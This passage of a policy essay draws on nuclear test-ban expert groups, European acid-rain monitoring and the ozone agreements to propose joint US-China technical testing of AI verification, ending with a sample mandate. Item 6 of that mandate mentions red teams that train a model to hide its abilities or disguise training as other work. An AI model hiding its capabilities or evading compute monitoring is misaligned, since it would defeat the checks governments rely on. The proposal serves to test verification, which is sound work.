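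AI is a difficult case because the same data centre may serve customers, train commercial models and do military work. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how mixing civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Commercial secrets matter as well as government ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons because of concerns about proprietary information.

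Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust the third party, and the CIA penetrated earlier UN inspection teams in Iraq. Coe and Vaynman also expect agreements to be easier where states can monitor each other without help. Satellites can monitor missile silos and large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips in a data centre are computing.

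Joint fact-finding raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since a realistic test of a power meter requires access to a data centre. The two sides can reduce the risk of exposing secrets by using a site with no sensitive work and running only public models there. They would learn less about how the meter performs at a real military or company site, but that seems acceptable for a first trial.

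### When better monitoring narrows the room for agreement

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check these declarations, monitors would need records of how chips were used. With better analysis, the same records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Fearing this, the monitored country would provide less data. The other side would then be less certain about compliance, and domestic opponents of the treaty would use that uncertainty to demand more access, which would make the monitored country more fearful.

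Fact-finding can shrink the room for agreement, but it does not have to. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the strategic arms talks that produced the SALT I agreements partly to better satellite surveillance, which let each side check missiles without entering the other's bases. Better analysis of power readings might similarly let a host supply less detail for the same level of confidence. The effect depends on how much a monitoring method reveals about compliance compared with what else it reveals. Experts can measure both. For example, they could compare a meter that reports every second with one that reports every five minutes, and test how well each detects training and how much each reveals about the size of the model.

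Daley wants "filterability", which means that the host can verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, and that the information showing compliance can be separated from the rest. Testers would check what leaks when monitors repeat questions or combine the answers with other information. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a determined government.

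Daley also wants experts to test claims about evasion under conditions both sides have agreed on beforehand, with independent replication, stated margins of error and public disclosure of who paid for the work. A panel that both sides trust could handle the sensitive cases and publish its conclusions without the methods. This would have helped in 1959, when secrecy about decoupling kept critics from answering the argument. The United States and China have no such panel, and creating one could be as hard as the technical work.

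Daley's most practical proposal is to begin joint testing before governments settle their treaty positions, in short rounds whose results the experts can revise. The rounds might start as parallel national exercises or unofficial ones, and would measure what each method detects, what confidential information it reveals and how quickly it gives a warning. Daley considers the Group of Scientific Experts an imperfect model because it took two decades and could rely on existing arms control institutions.

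He accepts that these measures would only slow the cycle of suspicion. His argument also depends on both countries wanting to be warned about each other's progress. A country that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to give its rival that warning, even if the monitoring protected its secrets well.

### Acid rain and the ozone layer

Europe's agreements on air pollution are among the better examples of measurement coming before negotiation. In the 1970s Sweden and Norway blamed acid rain on sulphur from other countries. Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues (2019), in *Acid rain and air pollution*, describe how eleven Western countries studied the problem together and concluded in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. A monitoring programme called EMEP extended the work to Eastern Europe that year. Governments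 signed a general convention in 1979 and a protocol in 1985 that required sulphur cuts of at least 30 per cent.

EMEP used measurements and weather models to estimate how much sulphur each country sent to every other. Scientists called the resulting tables "blame matrices". *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004) reproduces the one for 2000, which shows that about 74,300 tonnes of sulphur fell on Norway. Some 13,300 tonnes came from Britain and only 3,700 from Norway itself.

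British delegates at first doubted that acid rain crossed borders. Valentin Sokolovsky, a Soviet participant, recalls that early shared measurements from EMEP in 1978 made that position harder to defend. Britain still stayed out of the 1985 protocol. Willem Kakebeeke, another participant, concludes that news coverage of dying forests, rather than better science, pushed governments to agree on the first firm cuts.

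The programme also accommodated the Soviet Union, which would not report its emissions by grid square because a map of them could have revealed where its industry was. In 1978 the Soviet Union planned instead to report how much sulphur crossed each 150-kilometre stretch of its border, and the 1985 protocol let countries cut either their emissions or these cross-border flows. Other countries could thus learn how much sulphur was reaching them without seeing a map of Soviet factories, but they had to trust Soviet calculations. Di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, judged EMEP's data necessary but not sufficient for verifying compliance, partly because countries reported their own emissions and no fully independent system checked them.

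Such trust would be harder to accept for AI, where a secret violation could bring a military advantage. AI models also change from year to year in a way that sulphur does not. EMEP's laboratory work is a closer parallel. Its early measurements were hard to compare until the participating laboratories went through rigorous cross-checks. Similarly, the government AI institutes had to share code before their scores on the same mathematics test agreed.

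Diplomacy and science advanced together in the effort to protect the ozone layer. *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a history of the negotiations, dates the decision to set up a negotiating group to 1981 and the first comprehensive scientific assessment to 1985. Also in 1985, governments concluded a general convention and British scientists published evidence of the hole over Antarctica, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). Governments agreed to control the chemicals responsible in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

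The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its controls from 1990 and "at least every four years thereafter", using the latest evidence (Montreal Protocol Assessment Panels, *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*). WMO and UNEP's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994) lists new assessments in 1989 and 1991, followed by amendments in 1990 and 1992. The dates do not prove that the assessments caused the amendments, but NOAA, an American agency that helped prepare the assessments, says they guided policymakers. Because everyone expected new findings, a government could change its position without appearing to go back on its word.

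The interval would need to be much shorter for AI. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete continued to double every 4.7 months, it would grow about 1,200-fold in four years. AI companies also control much of the evidence that a joint group would need, whereas no government or company owned the atmosphere that ozone scientists studied.

### Facts first, politics first, or both at once

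| Order | Example | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts first | Conference of Experts, 1958 | gave diplomats a monitoring system to negotiate over | new data undercut the finding once talks had begun |
| Facts first | Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | tested a seismic network before the 1994 talks | almost eighteen years passed before those talks |
| Politics first | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | set a clear limit of 150 kt | no joint measurement of yields until 1988 |
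| Both at once | ozone agreements, from 1981 | let governments tighten rules as evidence improved | required governments already willing to negotiate |

The case for negotiating first is that governments can improve an imperfect agreement over time. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. He recommends starting with a limited system for AI that governments can strengthen quickly when they have the political will. But early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite them. That failure led governments to strengthen the inspections, but a comparable failure with AI might do too much harm for this approach to be acceptable.

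Working on both at once seems best when governments are ready to negotiate. Experts can then answer diplomats' questions, and diplomats can drop ideas that nobody could verify. The United States and China are not yet ready to negotiate limits on AI, though they are discussing an incident channel. They should therefore start the technical work now and continue the political talks, without making either wait for the other. Eisenhower was right that technical work could begin before a political agreement, but it would be a mistake to require a treaty to pass a technical test before serious negotiations could start.

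### Rules for a technical group

The group's mandate should specify what its findings commit governments to do. The leaders of 1958 left this open, and settling it might have kept their conference from taking place. A first AI group should therefore take on a question small enough that neither government risks much by being clear about those commitments. The Group of Scientific Experts had a similarly limited task.

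A range is better than a single figure, as long as readers can see where the range comes from. The 1958 report's range for unidentified earthquakes hid a disagreement between the two sides. An AI group should publish each team's estimate separately, with its margin of error, and explain why the estimates differ.

The teams should also decide how to handle data before they see any. Both sides' magnitudes for the Nevada explosions depended partly on which stations they left out. With AI tests, the equivalent choice is whether to count attempts that failed because of faulty software. The rules should also cover new evidence. Soviet scientists had no chance to check the Hardtack II data before the US government published its conclusions.

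Experts should study evasion from the first meeting. The 1958 experts barely studied it and missed decoupling, which muffles a nuclear test's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Experts should estimate both how well an evasion method would work and how hard it would be to carry out. Decoupling sounded less alarming once engineers had worked out how long a cavity would take to dig.

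Finally, experts should let governments decide how much risk is acceptable, and governments have to be available to make that decision. In 1958 Fisk could not get an answer from Washington. In 1959 the experts on high-altitude tests did better by listing alternatives in some areas.

### A sample mandate

A first mandate for an American and Chinese group could fit on one page:

1. **Questions.** In its first six months, the group will measure how much results differ when an American and a Chinese team test the same open-weight models on the same mathematics and programming tasks. In the next six, it will measure how well power meters distinguish training from other work on both countries' chips, and what else the readings reveal.
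2. **Status.** The findings do not commit either government to accept a limit on AI. Neither government will delay other talks on AI to wait for them.
3. **Members.** Each government will appoint eight experts, including a statistician and at least two people fluent in both languages. All members will disclose their employers and funding.
4. **Data.** Before each test, the teams will agree in writing on the tasks, computing budgets, scoring and reasons for excluding an attempt. Afterwards they will exchange code and full records. If they still disagree about an exclusion, they will report the result both ways.
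5. **New evidence.** A government that has evidence against a finding will give it to the other at least fourteen days before publishing it. The group will meet within that time.
6. **Evasion.** Each side will appoint a separate team to try to mislead the tests, for example by training a model to hide its abilities or by disguising training as other work. The group will report how often these attempts succeed and what they cost, but not how to repeat them.
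7. **Reports.** Every six months, the group will publish each team's estimates and a list of requested data that it did not receive, with any reasons given. It will describe options without saying which risks are acceptable. Both teams will check the English and Chinese texts against each other before signing.
8. **Expiry.** Each finding will lapse after twelve months unless both teams renew it.
9. **Decisions.** Each government will name an official to answer the group's questions about its mandate within ten days.

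Recruiting members may be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The group would probably have to borrow staff from companies, which is one reason for the disclosure rule.

The question about power meters comes second because answering it requires access to data centres, while either side can download an open-weight model. If the governments could not agree on the mandate, their testing institutes could still run the first set of tests separately under a published protocol and compare the results later.
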